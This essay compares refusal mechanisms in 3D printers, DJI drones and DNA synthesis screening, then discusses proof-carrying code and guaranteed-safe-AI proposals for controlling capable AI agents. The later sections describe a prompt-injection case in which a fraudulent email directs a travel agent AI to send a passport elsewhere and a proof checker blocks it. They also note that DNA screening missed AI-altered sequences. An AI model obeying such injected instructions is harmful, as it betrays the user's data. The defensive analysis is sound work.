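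Much may depend on whether a state can prohibit unlicensed people from making guns. If it can, a printer that refuses gun parts mostly prevents something that is already illegal, and adds little burden on the right to bear arms. If it can't, the blocker would stop unlicensed people from doing something the Constitution protects, and an exemption for licensed gunsmiths would not help them.

No lawsuit against either state's blocking rule is known as of October 2026. Neither rule has yet stopped anyone from printing anything, so anyone who sued now would face the problem that ended the Second Amendment claim in New Jersey, where the Third Circuit found that no challenger had said the law stopped them from printing a gun.

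## How have drones and DNA synthesisers that refuse fared?

For more than a decade, drones from the Chinese company DJI would not fly into listed zones such as airports. The check was accurate, but DJI could remove it, and in January 2025 the company replaced the blocks in the United States with warnings. Companies that make DNA to order still check for dangerous sequences. This is harder than checking a drone's location, and in 2025 researchers showed that the screening missed thousands of altered sequences. However, the companies run the machines themselves and could close most of the gap by updating their software.

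### How a drone checks its position

In 2013, DJI introduced geofencing, which sets a virtual boundary around a place. According to Fortune (2015), the drone found its position by GPS and compared it with a map of no-fly zones. The app warned the user when the drone was in or near a zone, and the drone would not fly into one.

For a circular zone the comparison is a short calculation. Write *φ* for latitude and *λ* for longitude, both in radians, and *R* for the Earth's radius, about 6,371 km. Over short distances, the drone's distance from the centre of the zone is approximately

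*d* = *R*√((*φ*₁ − *φ*₂)² + (cos *φ*₁ · (*λ*₁ − *λ*₂))²),

and the drone refuses if *d* is less than the zone's radius. Suppose a drone is at 40.00° north, 75.00° west, and the centre of an invented zone is at 40.02° north, 75.03° west. The drone is 2.2 km too far south and 2.6 km too far east, so *d* is about 3.4 km. If the map gives the zone a radius of 3 km, the drone flies. If it gives 4 km, the drone refuses.

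A consumer GPS receiver is usually accurate to within several metres, so when a drone wrongly refuses to fly, the cause is nearly always an error in its map. The map must also be updated when the law changes. Fortune reported that DJI was working with AirMap, an airspace data supplier, to add temporary restrictions such as those over stadiums during events.

In January 2015 a DJI drone crashed on the White House grounds, and the company announced an update that would disable its drones within 15.5 miles of central Washington and restrict flights near more than 10,000 airports. DJI called the update mandatory, but Kedmey (2015) reported that most owners could decline it and would miss only later features.

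### What the hard blocks achieved

The most useful evidence comes from Tampa, Florida, where Wallace, Kiernan and colleagues recorded 258 flights in 19 days with a receiver that detects DJI drones (*Evaluating Small UAS Operations and National Airspace System Interference Using AeroScope*, 2019). DJI had four kinds of zone at the time, and they overlapped, so the shares in the table add up to more than 100%.

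| Zone | What happened there | Flights detected | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted | The drone refused to fly | 0 | 0% |
| Authorization | The drone refused until the user overrode the block | 2 | 0.8% |
| Enhanced Warning | The user had to acknowledge a warning | 129 | 50% |
| Warning | The app showed a notice | 227 | 88% |

Wallace and colleagues concluded that geofencing protects an area only if it restricts flight. But the zones differ in more than their rules. Many people in Tampa live or work inside a warning zone, where flying can be lawful, while few have a reason to launch a drone beside a runway. If 1% of flights entered a Restricted Zone when nothing blocked them, there would still be about a 7% chance of seeing none among 258 flights. The study had no comparison group without blocks because the receiver could not detect other makers' drones.

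The researchers also counted up to 93 possible violations of the federal drone rules, including 47 flights above 400 feet and 42 at night, though some of the pilots may have had waivers. A map of forbidden places does not stop flights that are unlawful because of their height or the time of day.

AVweb's *ERAU Study Finds Drone Collision Risks Near Airports* describes a later study at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University, which also found that geofencing did little unless it imposed strict restrictions. The researchers recommended connecting manufacturers' geofences to the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) system for authorising flights, which would have let a drone refuse an unauthorised flight and accept an authorised one in the same place.

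### Why DJI removed the blocks

On 13 January 2025, DJI's apps in the United States began showing the former Restricted Zones as Enhanced Warning Zones, with boundaries from the FAA's official data. A pilot who gets the alert can dismiss it and fly on. DJI (2025) said it had made similar changes in the UK and several EU countries from January 2024.

DJI gave practical reasons. Even when the FAA's automated system instantly approved a flight near an airport, the pilot had to apply to DJI and wait for an employee to unlock the drone. This delayed businesses and, more seriously, public safety agencies doing lifesaving work. DJI had also based its airport zones on an international standard that did not always match the FAA's map, so pilots were unsure where they could fly. As with Photoshop's refusals, the system blocked lawful uses even though its detection was correct.

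DJI could have solved both problems by adopting the FAA's map and unlocking drones automatically for approved flights, much as the Embry-Riddle researchers proposed. Instead, it adopted the map and dropped the block. Its argument about responsibility does support removing the block. DJI said that regulators hold the operator responsible for a flight and that none had required geofencing in more than ten years. It also said the system had always been a tool for education, not enforcement, which is hard to reconcile with a system that stopped drones from flying.

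Some observers suspected a political motive. Moore notes in *DJI replaces geofences with advisories* that the announcement came ten days after the Commerce Department published a notice that prepared the way for a ban on DJI's drones. DJI denied any connection, and the earlier changes in Europe support its account.

### What regulators wanted

The FAA did not object publicly. A spokesperson said the agency "does not require geofencing from drone manufacturers," according to PetaPixel's *DJI Gets Rid of No-Fly Zones, Users Expected to Fly Safely* (2025). The FAA also told Hunterbrook that operators must follow its rules and get authorisation where they need it (*China's DJI, World's Largest Drone Manufacturer, No Longer Blocks Flights Over Airports*).

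European law goes a little further. Since January 2024, according to DJI, manufacturers have had to let users download and display the zones that national authorities publish. The law does not require drones to refuse to fly there. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA and DJI collaborate to improve awareness* reports that DJI's drones with a European class label have relied exclusively on official maps since January 2026. The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, says each member state is responsible for defining its own zones.

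In an Associated Press report carried by The Independent, some experts said the FAA should consider requiring all manufacturers to build in geofencing. Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* reported that Brendan Schulman, DJI's former head of policy, said there was "substantial evidence" that automatic geofencing had contributed significantly to aviation safety. DJI said the change in Europe had produced no evidence of increased risk. Neither Schulman nor DJI published supporting evidence with the claim.

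Regulators rely more on tracing than on refusal. Remote ID, which DJI compares to a licence plate, makes a drone broadcast its identity and location. ASSURE's *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis* (2025), an FAA-funded study that Wallace led, reports that by April 2025 only 50% of registrations under the commercial rules and 31% of recreational ones had Remote ID. Receivers have a range of about ten miles at most, and no network combines what they detect. Recreational drones under 250 grams do not need Remote ID in the United States. DJI's old system had blocked these drones too, so the change left them with neither refusal nor required tracing.

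### Incursions before and after

ASSURE predicted that removing the blocks would increase incursions into protected airspace, but its data collection ended before they were removed. The available before-and-after figures are the FAA's counts of reported drone sightings near airports. The first-quarter figures for 2024 and 2025 come from The Debrief, and the others from Magill (2026), *FAA Data Shows Drone Sightings Near Airports Nearly Doubled in Second Quarter*.

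| Quarter | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | 327 | 411 | 320 |
| April to June | – | 617 | 601 |
| July to September | – | 532 | – |
| October to December | – | 304 | – |

Reports rose by about 26% between the first quarters of 2024 and 2025, which would fit ASSURE's prediction. In the first quarter of 2026, with the blocks still gone, they were slightly below the 2024 level. The near doubling in Magill's headline is mostly seasonal, since the second quarter of 2025 had just as many reports.

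These counts are a poor measure of the effect of DJI's decision. They include every maker's drones, and pilots can be mistaken. In June 2026, a JetBlue pilot reported striking a drone at about 3,000 feet, but inspectors found no damage to the aircraft. Near three airports, the places where ASSURE's sensors detected most drone flights did not predict where people reported sightings. The blocks also disappeared gradually, because owners had to connect the app to the internet and accept the update.

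According to DroneXL (2026), the US Forest Service counted 218 drone sightings over active wildfires in 2025, more than in the previous seven years combined. But 184 of these were at two Los Angeles fires that were already burning when DJI made the change. The other 34 exceed the earlier yearly average, which must have been 31 or less, but the size of the increase can't be calculated without the earlier total.

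In the week before DJI removed the blocks, one of the Los Angeles drones hit a firefighting plane and punched a hole in its wing. Moore reports that the plane's path seems to have been outside the temporary no-fly area, so a geofence that followed the official map might not have stopped the drone. The operator pleaded guilty and paid $65,000 in restitution. His defence had argued that the drone's geofencing failed to stop him. Whatever the legal merit of that argument, a side effect of refusal is that people used to a device that blocks forbidden flights may assume that any flight it allows is permitted.

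ASSURE's sensors recorded drone flights at several sites in Indiana and Florida between November 2023 and November 2024, and the group plans a follow-on project. If that project returns to the same sites, it could provide better evidence by comparing how many DJI drones enter the former Restricted Zones with and without the blocks.

### How DNA suppliers check an order

A laboratory that needs a piece of DNA can send its sequence to a company, which makes the molecule and ships it. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, by Nicole Wheeler, Eric Horvitz and others, calls this step a key choke point because it is where a digital design becomes physical. Printing is the equivalent step in making a gun part.

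A DNA sequence can be written with four letters. Screening software measures how similar an ordered sequence is to those in a database of sequences from dangerous organisms and toxins. If the similarity is above a threshold, the company holds the order. Like a shape comparison for gun parts, this method can recognise a listed sequence after small changes, and its errors depend on the threshold.

Unlike a print job that a printer refuses, a flagged DNA order usually goes to a member of staff, who can ask who the customer is and what the DNA is for. A vaccine laboratory with a good reason to study a dangerous virus may therefore get a sequence that a stranger would not. Strictly, only the flagging is content-level refusal. The staff review is vetting, and it gives lawful users a way to get approval, which Photoshop's customers lacked when the program stopped them from opening their own scans.

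### Rules for suppliers and benchtop machines

Governments have mostly relied on purchasing conditions and guidance. Under a US framework of April 2024, agencies that fund life-science research were to make their grantees buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders. A similar condition covered benchtop synthesisers, which laboratories buy and run themselves. The conditions were due to apply from April 2025, but in May 2025 an executive order directed the White House science office to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. That deadline passed in August 2025, and it is uncertain which terms bind buyers in October 2026. British guidance of October 2024 is voluntary.

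A condition on public funding gives suppliers a commercial motive to screen, but it does not bind buyers who spend private money, and a supplier with no publicly funded customers has less reason to comply. A summary by IDT, a company that makes DNA, quotes a recommendation that governments create incentives for good screening, "as the U.S. has done recently".

Benchtop DNA synthesisers are much closer to 3D printers. Nobody at a DNA company sees the order, so the manufacturer has to build the check into the machine or make the machine send each sequence to a server. Both options have the same drawbacks as they do for printers. The owner also has physical possession of the machine, and nobody reviews the sequences unless the manufacturer provides a reviewer.

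### The 2025 test and repair

In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) tested whether existing screening software would recognise altered versions of known dangerous proteins, and thousands passed undetected. Horvitz, one of the researchers, writes in *The Paraphrase Project*, a page about the work, that the team worked with four commercial DNA synthesis companies to find the gaps and develop patches.

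The patches updated the databases and adjusted the software. GlobalSpec reports that in a second trial the tools caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences. The researchers worked only with computer predictions, so nobody knows how many of the missed 3% would produce a working protein, and the 3% is not the share of real threats that would get through. The 97% also leaves out false positives, which the patches may have increased.

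The test used altered versions of known threats, as Columbia's test with conversion devices did. An expert comment published by the Science Media Centre calls predicting entirely new dangerous proteins a significant future challenge. Even after the patch, DNA screening can miss such proteins, just as any deny-list can miss threats that are not on it.

DNA suppliers can deliver a repair easily, but printer makers cannot. Once a supplier installs a patch, it applies to every later order, whereas drone and printer owners have to accept an update one machine at a time. The patch does not affect orders to suppliers that do not screen.

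### Why accuracy did not decide the outcome

A drone can check almost exactly whether it is in a restricted area, while a DNA supplier has to judge whether a sequence is too similar to a dangerous one. Yet DJI abandoned its simpler check. Customers complained about delays caused by the blocks, which regulators had not asked for and competitors did not have to include. DJI bore the burden of a safety measure that mainly benefited people on other aircraft.

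False alarms cost DNA suppliers money too. As an invented example, suppose a supplier wrongly flags one order in 200 and a reviewer takes an hour to clear each one. The reviews would take about 500 hours for every 100,000 orders. The supplier can spread the cost over all its customers, and the customer with the flagged order waits but can still get the DNA. DJI's review also led to an unlock, but the delay was much harder to justify because the review duplicated an approval that the pilot already had from the FAA.

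Who keeps the list also matters. DJI's own map conflicted with the regulator's, whereas the FAA can change both the rule and the official map. In DNA screening, governments publish lists of controlled pathogens and toxins, but software suppliers turn them into databases of sequences and decide what else to include. Software from different suppliers can therefore give different results for the same order.

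The table adds banknote detection, which probably deters casual copying by an unknown amount, and gun-part blocking, which no state yet requires.

| Case | What the device checks | Who keeps the list | Who controls the device | What a wrong refusal costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banknotes | Content: marks that the issuer adds to the note | Central banks and their suppliers, mostly in secret | The owner, usually with closed software from the manufacturer | A designer cannot use a lawful scan and must ask for an approved image |
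| Gun parts in 3D printers (planned) | Content: the object's shape or the printer's instructions | Undecided; New York may keep a library | The owner, who can often replace the firmware | A lost print, or repeated refusals for someone whose products resemble gun parts |
| DJI drones in the US, until January 2025 | Position | DJI; the FAA now supplies the map for the warnings | The owner, with software and updates from DJI | A late or missed flight, including emergency work |
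| DNA from a supplier | Content: similarity to listed sequences | Software firms and suppliers, drawing partly on government lists | The supplier | A delayed order and the cost of staff review |
| DNA from a benchtop machine | Content: similarity to listed sequences | The manufacturer or its software supplier | The laboratory that owns it | A stopped experiment until the manufacturer clears the sequence |

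## What would change if the device demanded a proof?

The devices described so far use a detector to decide whether to run each job. A proof-gated device would instead require whoever submits a job to prove that it meets a specification, and the device would only check the proof. It would never run a job that broke the specification, as long as the proof checker was sound and nobody had replaced it. But the specification itself could be wrong, and nobody has yet written one for gun parts that is both precise and correct.

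### Programs that carry proofs

The idea comes from operating systems. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, considered how an operating system's kernel, its central program, could safely run code from a source that it has no reason to trust. Their answer was to make the code's author supply a proof that the code is safe. Necula (1997), in *Proof-Carrying Code*, describes the method in more detail:

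1. The receiving computer's designer publishes a safety policy, which lists what a program may do and what must be true before it does it.
2. The program's author uses the policy and the code to work out a logical statement, the verification condition. If the statement is true, the program obeys the policy.
3. The author proves the statement and attaches the proof to the program.
4. The receiving computer works out the statement again from the code it received, and checks that the attached proof really proves it.
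5. If the proof is valid, the computer runs the program as often as it likes without checking again. Otherwise it refuses.

Suppose the policy lets a program read memory cells 100 to 199, and the program asks the user for a number *n* and reads cell 100 + *n*. The verification condition is that 100 + *n* lies between 100 and 199 for every *n* the user could enter. This is false for *n* = 150, so no valid proof exists and the computer refuses the program. If the author adds an instruction that stops the program unless *n* is between 0 and 99, the statement becomes

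if 0 ≤ *n* ≤ 99, then 100 ≤ 100 + *n* ≤ 199,

and the proof is to add 100 to each part of the first inequality.

The computer doesn't need to know who wrote the program. A proof copied from another program will usually fail, because it proves a different statement. If someone alters both the code and the proof but the check still succeeds, the altered code also obeys the policy.

Finding a proof can be very hard, but checking one is easy. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) cites a 300-line checker for general mathematical proofs. The program that works out the verification condition must also be correct, and in one commercial version of proof-carrying code it had 23,000 lines. A mistake in that program would lead the computer to accept a valid proof of the wrong statement.

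### From programs to machines

Tegmark and Omohundro want to extend the method to physical devices through "provable contracts", in which secure hardware checks that an action complies with a formal specification before the device carries it out. Without a proof of safety, DNA synthesisers would not operate and drones would not fly. Tegmark and Omohundro are concerned about AI systems too capable for people to supervise, and their main argument is that even a very intelligent system cannot prove a false statement.

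*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a wider family of proposals, each with three parts. A world model describes what an action would do, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier provides a guarantee that the system meets the specification. Necula's policy concerns what a program does to memory, so it needs only a model of the processor, whereas a specification about whether a drone will hurt anyone needs a model of wind, batteries and people.

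By 2026 researchers were applying the idea to AI agents, programs that send messages or spend money on someone's behalf. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a system in which an agent must attach a proof to every action, and a program called the Airlock carries out the action only if the proof is valid. In one example, a travel agency's AI agent books a trip for a family. It may commit at most €2,000, and may send the passport only to the designated consulate. A fraudulent email tells the agent to send the passport to another address. The agent tries, but cannot prove that this recipient is the consulate, so the Airlock blocks the action without needing to recognise the fraud.

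Two other papers take similar approaches. *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026) has a solver check each proposed action against human-written safety rules. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) requires a short certificate that an action meets an agreed condition, however the agent works internally. Ciliberto and colleagues concede that enforcement cannot fix an agreement whose terms are wrong.

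### A verdict in place of a proof

New York's rule has the same form as a proof-gated device, in that the printer must hold every job until a detector has "determined" that the file would not produce a firearm or an illegal part. But the determination can be statistical, based for example on a neural network's score falling below a threshold. The rule also places the burden on the seller, who must supply a printer with a working detector, while a proof-gated printer would require the owner, or the owner's software, to justify each job.

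The statute's wording is too loose to serve as a specification. It defines blocking technology by whether a file "would produce" a gun part, but defines the detector by whether the file "can be used" to make a printer produce one. These tests can give different results for a keyring charm shaped like a pistol frame, because the file as it stands prints a harmless charm, but someone could enlarge it first. The law also covers parts "designed and intended" for conversion, and neither a proof about a shape nor a detector can establish intent.

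Ciliberto and colleagues offer a compromise for conditions that can't be written as a formula. The family in their example wants good hotels, so the parties agree on an AI model and a fixed prompt to rate them. The model's recorded rating is treated as true, and the agent must prove that a hotel's rating is at least 7 out of 10 before booking it. A printer could likewise require proof that a named detector had examined this exact file and cleared it. This would fit New York's wording and stop anyone from swapping the file after the check, but the proof would be only as reliable as the detector.

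### Three specifications for a printer

Three possible specifications for a 3D printer show how much depends on the choice. These are illustrations, not proposals from the literature.

With a signed list, the printer accepts a job only if a trusted authority has signed the model file. The signature is the proof, and checking it takes a fraction of a second. It shows that whoever holds the signing key approved this exact file, so a gun part gets through only if the authority approves it by mistake or loses control of the key.

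A printer that demanded a proof would refuse new objects until someone approved them. If an owner prints 200 objects a year and designs 60 of them at home, the printer would initially refuse those 60, while a detector with a false-positive rate of 1% would wrongly refuse about two of the 200. If the authority used a detector to keep up with requests, approvals would again be subject to the detector's errors.

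The printer also receives G-code, while the authority signed a model file. The slicer would therefore have to prove that the G-code builds the signed model. For each layer *j*, it could show that

area(*G*ⱼ Δ *M*ⱼ) ≤ *τ*,

where *G*ⱼ is the region that the nozzle fills, *M*ⱼ is the cross-section of the model at that height, *G*ⱼ Δ *M*ⱼ is the area that belongs to one but not the other, and *τ* is a small tolerance. The printer could check one layer at a time, without storing the whole file or guessing what the object is.

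**The distance rule.** The printer accepts a job only with a proof that its shape differs from every gun part in a library by more than a set amount:

*D*(*x*, *L*) > *t* for every part *L* in the library,

where *x* is the object, *D* is a measure of difference and *t* is the threshold. The rule would have to define *D* exactly. If the program picked new random points for each comparison, an object close to the threshold could pass one day and fail the next.

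On the invented objects compared earlier, the rule fails just as an ordinary detector using the same measure would. Any threshold that lets the owner prove that the shelf bracket is far enough from the library part also allows a proof for the new gun part. The proof guarantees that the printer applies the rule correctly, but does not improve the rule.

The owner's computer could instead do the comparison and send the printer a proof that is quick to check. This would suit printers with weak processors, and the design would never leave the owner's home. Any slicer, including an open-source one, could produce the proof because, unlike a digital signature, it needs no secret key. The owner would not be tied to the manufacturer's program.

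But the computer would need the library, which New York's law requires officials to keep unpublished. The state could instead release just a numerical description of each shape. With the 1,024 numbers per object that Pham and colleagues used, 2,100 designs would take up less than 10 megabytes. Publishing these descriptions would reveal much less than publishing the blueprints, but it would also let people test how close a design can come to a listed part before the printer refuses it.

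**The function rule.** This is what the lawmakers actually want: the object cannot serve as a working gun part. Written out, it is

for every material *m*, assembly *a* and use *u*, *W*(*x*, *m*, *a*, *u*) is false,

where *W* means that object *x*, made of material *m*, combined with other parts as in *a* and used as in *u*, works as a gun part.

A proof would need a model of the material, the other parts that someone might attach, and the use. The file records neither the material nor the other parts, and the use determines what "working" means, since a part that fails after one shot might or might not count. If the model included 10 plastics, 1,000 other parts and 20 kinds of use, the proof would have to cover 200,000 combinations. A computer might manage that, but the proof would not cover any other part that someone designed later.

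A complete model would create the opposite problem. Many ordinary tubes, blocks and springs could probably be useful in some gun, so the statement would be false for them and the printer would refuse them. It would also refuse a harmless object if the owner's software failed to find a proof for it.

Dalrymple and colleagues discuss "conservative" specifications, which guarantee safety but also rule out some safe outputs. For a printer, such a specification might require proof that the object would break under a load far below what any gun part must withstand. A thin vase would pass, but a shelf bracket would not, because it has to carry weight.

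| Specification | What a valid proof establishes | Lawful jobs refused | Prohibited jobs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed list | The authority approved this model | Everything that it has not approved | Gun parts approved by mistake |
| Distance rule | The shape is far enough from every library part | Harmless objects with similar shapes | New designs that differ enough |
| Function rule | No combination in the model makes a working gun part | Objects that could be gun parts, and those without a known proof | Parts that work in a way the model leaves out |

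### The same rules for a banknote

A signed list would be hopeless for an office printer, where almost every page is new. Every letter and photograph would need approval.

The equivalent of the distance rule is that the page does not contain the mark central banks put on their notes. For the EURion constellation, this means no five circles on the page have the right ten distances between them. For the textbook watermark described earlier, it means the average *c* is no higher than 1. Both conditions are precise enough for a proof, but the printer can check either one itself, so requiring a proof would add little. The printer would accept notes without the mark and refuse a designer who has permission to copy a marked one.

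The function rule would require that nobody could spend the printed page as money. A proof would need a model of the paper, the ink, the back of the note and how carefully shop assistants look at it. Central banks don't need such a model because a counterfeiter copies the mark that printers detect along with the note, but gun parts have no such mark.

Proofs also conflict with the secrecy of the Counterfeit Deterrence System. In Necula's scheme the safety policy is public, since no one can prove compliance with a rule they haven't seen. Dalrymple and colleagues consider this openness an advantage because outsiders can examine and challenge the specification. A public banknote rule would let researchers check how often it stops lawful work. But central banks would probably not want to put their secret watermark on every owner's computer.

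### Which failures a proof would remove

A proof removes mistakes in applying a rule. The table sorts the problems from the earlier sections.

| Problem | Would requiring a proof remove it? |
|---|---|
| C3PO misclassified 6% to 8% of its test images of G-code | Yes, if the slicer proves that the G-code builds a model that meets the rule |
| The printer must trust one approved slicer | Yes, since any slicer could supply the proof |
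| A gun design is too new for the library | No, the distance rule permits it |
| Photoshop refused scans that a designer had permission to use | Only if the rule is changed to accept permission |
| An owner installs firmware without the check | No, the checker is gone |
| Old printers, printing presses and other makers' drones have no check | No, they are outside the scheme |
| DJI removed its own blocks | No, the company could remove a proof requirement too |

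Requiring a proof would solve fewer problems than one might expect, because many detectors already apply their rules correctly. Columbia's geometric signature compares a calculated distance with a threshold. Even if it calculated every distance exactly, the few altered devices it missed would still be on the wrong side of the threshold.

Perfect recognition would add only about 0.02 percentage points in the earlier example, where a detector stopped about 48% of gun prints. The gain would be larger in firmware, where recognition is harder. The hypothetical firmware detector that stopped 72% of prints of known designs would stop 90% if it recognised every one it checked.

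Permission is easier to specify than purpose. A banknote rule could accept a page if it has no mark or if the issuing central bank has signed a permission for that file. Similarly, a drone could accept a flight if it stays outside the restricted zones or has a signed authorisation from the regulator. This would have helped the designer and the pilots who already had approval but still had to wait for DJI. The device would only have to check a signature, not an elaborate proof. But this would no longer be pure content-level refusal, because the outcome would depend partly on who had permission.

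Tegmark and Omohundro would counter replaced checkers with hardware that detects tampering and erases its cryptographic keys. This works well when the attacker needs the keys, as with a phone that stores private messages. A 3D printer doesn't need keys to move its nozzle, so erasing them might not disable it. Designers could make the printer depend on the keys, or add a fuse that disables the machine when someone opens it. But owners open printers to repair them, and Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge that attackers could trigger such a mechanism to disable hardware.

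Ciliberto and colleagues avoid this difficulty because the Airlock holds the family's passport and the agent has no other way to send it. A DNA supplier is in a similar position because the customer never touches the machine, so a proof requirement would be much harder to get around there than in a home printer.

### Can anyone prove things about physical machines?

Andrew Dickson doubts that proofs can deliver what the advocates promise. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), he argues that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world. For example, engineers used a verification tool to show that the landing software for the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021, was free of certain internal faults, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. Dickson reports that about half of Mars missions have failed and that software accounts for about 20%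 of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

Dickson also considers the proposal for DNA synthesisers. He argues that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating its effects on a human body for years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. *Formal Verification is Overrated* says such a proof would require a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

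A commenter on Dickson's essay replied that he was attacking a broader claim than the one Dalrymple and colleagues make. They suggest DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make *certain* pathogens, which requires a list of pathogens, not a simulated body. But they also give an example in which an AI system verifies that a sequence's risk of harmful applications stays below a set bound. Dickson's objection is strong against that version but doesn't apply to the narrower one, which has the usual weakness of a deny-list. Choosing between the two versions is the same as choosing between the function rule and the distance rule.

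Omohundro answered Dickson in the discussion below his essay. He accepted that nobody can verify arbitrary systems, but said that engineers could design new ones that can be verified. They only have to put limits on what a machine will do, not predict it exactly. He wants infrastructure that a specified class of attackers provably cannot break, for example by stealing its keys.

A 3D printer's firmware could meet a specification of this kind, namely that the motors never move unless the checker has accepted the job. This is a statement about a program, like Necula's. Engineers have proved properties of an entire operating-system kernel, seL4, though Tegmark and Omohundro describe the effort as gargantuan. If the owner replaced the printer's firmware, the proof would no longer apply.

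Another commenter pointed out why harm to others is harder to rule out with a proof. A programmer can prove that a machine never runs two motors in opposite directions, because everything relevant is inside the machine. But to prove that a program will not trigger an unknown fault in someone else's server, the programmer would need to know about every such server. The function rule for gun parts has the same problem, since the danger comes partly from other parts that the printer has no information about.

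Dickson's last objection is that even if a proof about a DNA synthesiser is valid, a buyer has no easy way to know that it describes the machine on the bench. The wiring could be different or contain a hidden way in. Ciliberto and colleagues partly address this for software by using remote attestation, in which a computer supplies cryptographic evidence of which program it is running. No comparable method shows which plastic is in a printer or how well the printer is adjusted, and the function rule depends on both.

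Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They also calculate how uncertainty about the model weakens the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most *ε* at each step, a proof covering *n* steps holds in reality with probability at least

(1 − *ε*)ⁿ.

With *ε* = 0.1% and *n* = 1,000, this is about 37%. The calculation assumes that errors occur by chance, but someone trying to print a gun part would look for the cases the model gets wrong. If Anyone Builds It's *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, from writers who are very worried about AI, likewise warns that a proof may not hold if people are wrong about how the world works.

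Finding proofs is becoming less of an obstacle. Tegmark (2025) reported in *Provably Safe AI* that automatic verification of programs had improved from a 68% success rate to 96% in a year. AI systems asked to write programs together with proofs succeeded 82% of the time in Dafny, a language designed for verification, but only 27% in Lean, a language for mathematical proofs. Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that verification has fundamental limits, partly because some kinds of self-verification are NP-complete. For such problems, nobody knows a method that always finds a solution quickly, although a proposed solution can be checked quickly. That is a serious problem for a system that has to verify itself, but less so for a printer, which would only have to check a proof that someone else had found.

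Even with better theorem provers, someone still has to decide what to prove. Tegmark and Omohundro want people to write the specifications with AI's help, and recommend starting with properties that are easy to state, such as preventing access to a computer without valid credentials. A commenter with experience in cryptography gave a reason for caution even with such properties: researchers have often proved a system secure and later found a mistake in the proof or in their definition of security.

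Goldhaber and Omohundro (2024), in an essay also titled *Provably Safe AI*, describe projects that could test the approach. In the discussion that followed, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who had declined to co-author *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, challenged readers to write a specification for a biology laboratory that would block unsafe outcomes without blocking legitimate research on biological threats. He also offered to bet that nobody would produce a provably unpickable lock by the end of 2026, and one of that paper's co-authors accepted. Commenters immediately discussed what "picking" a lock means and whether a purpose-built device would count. One argued that finding a definition without unexpected gaps was a large part of the task. The co-author who took the bet later put the chance of winning it below 10%, because no relevant project had started.
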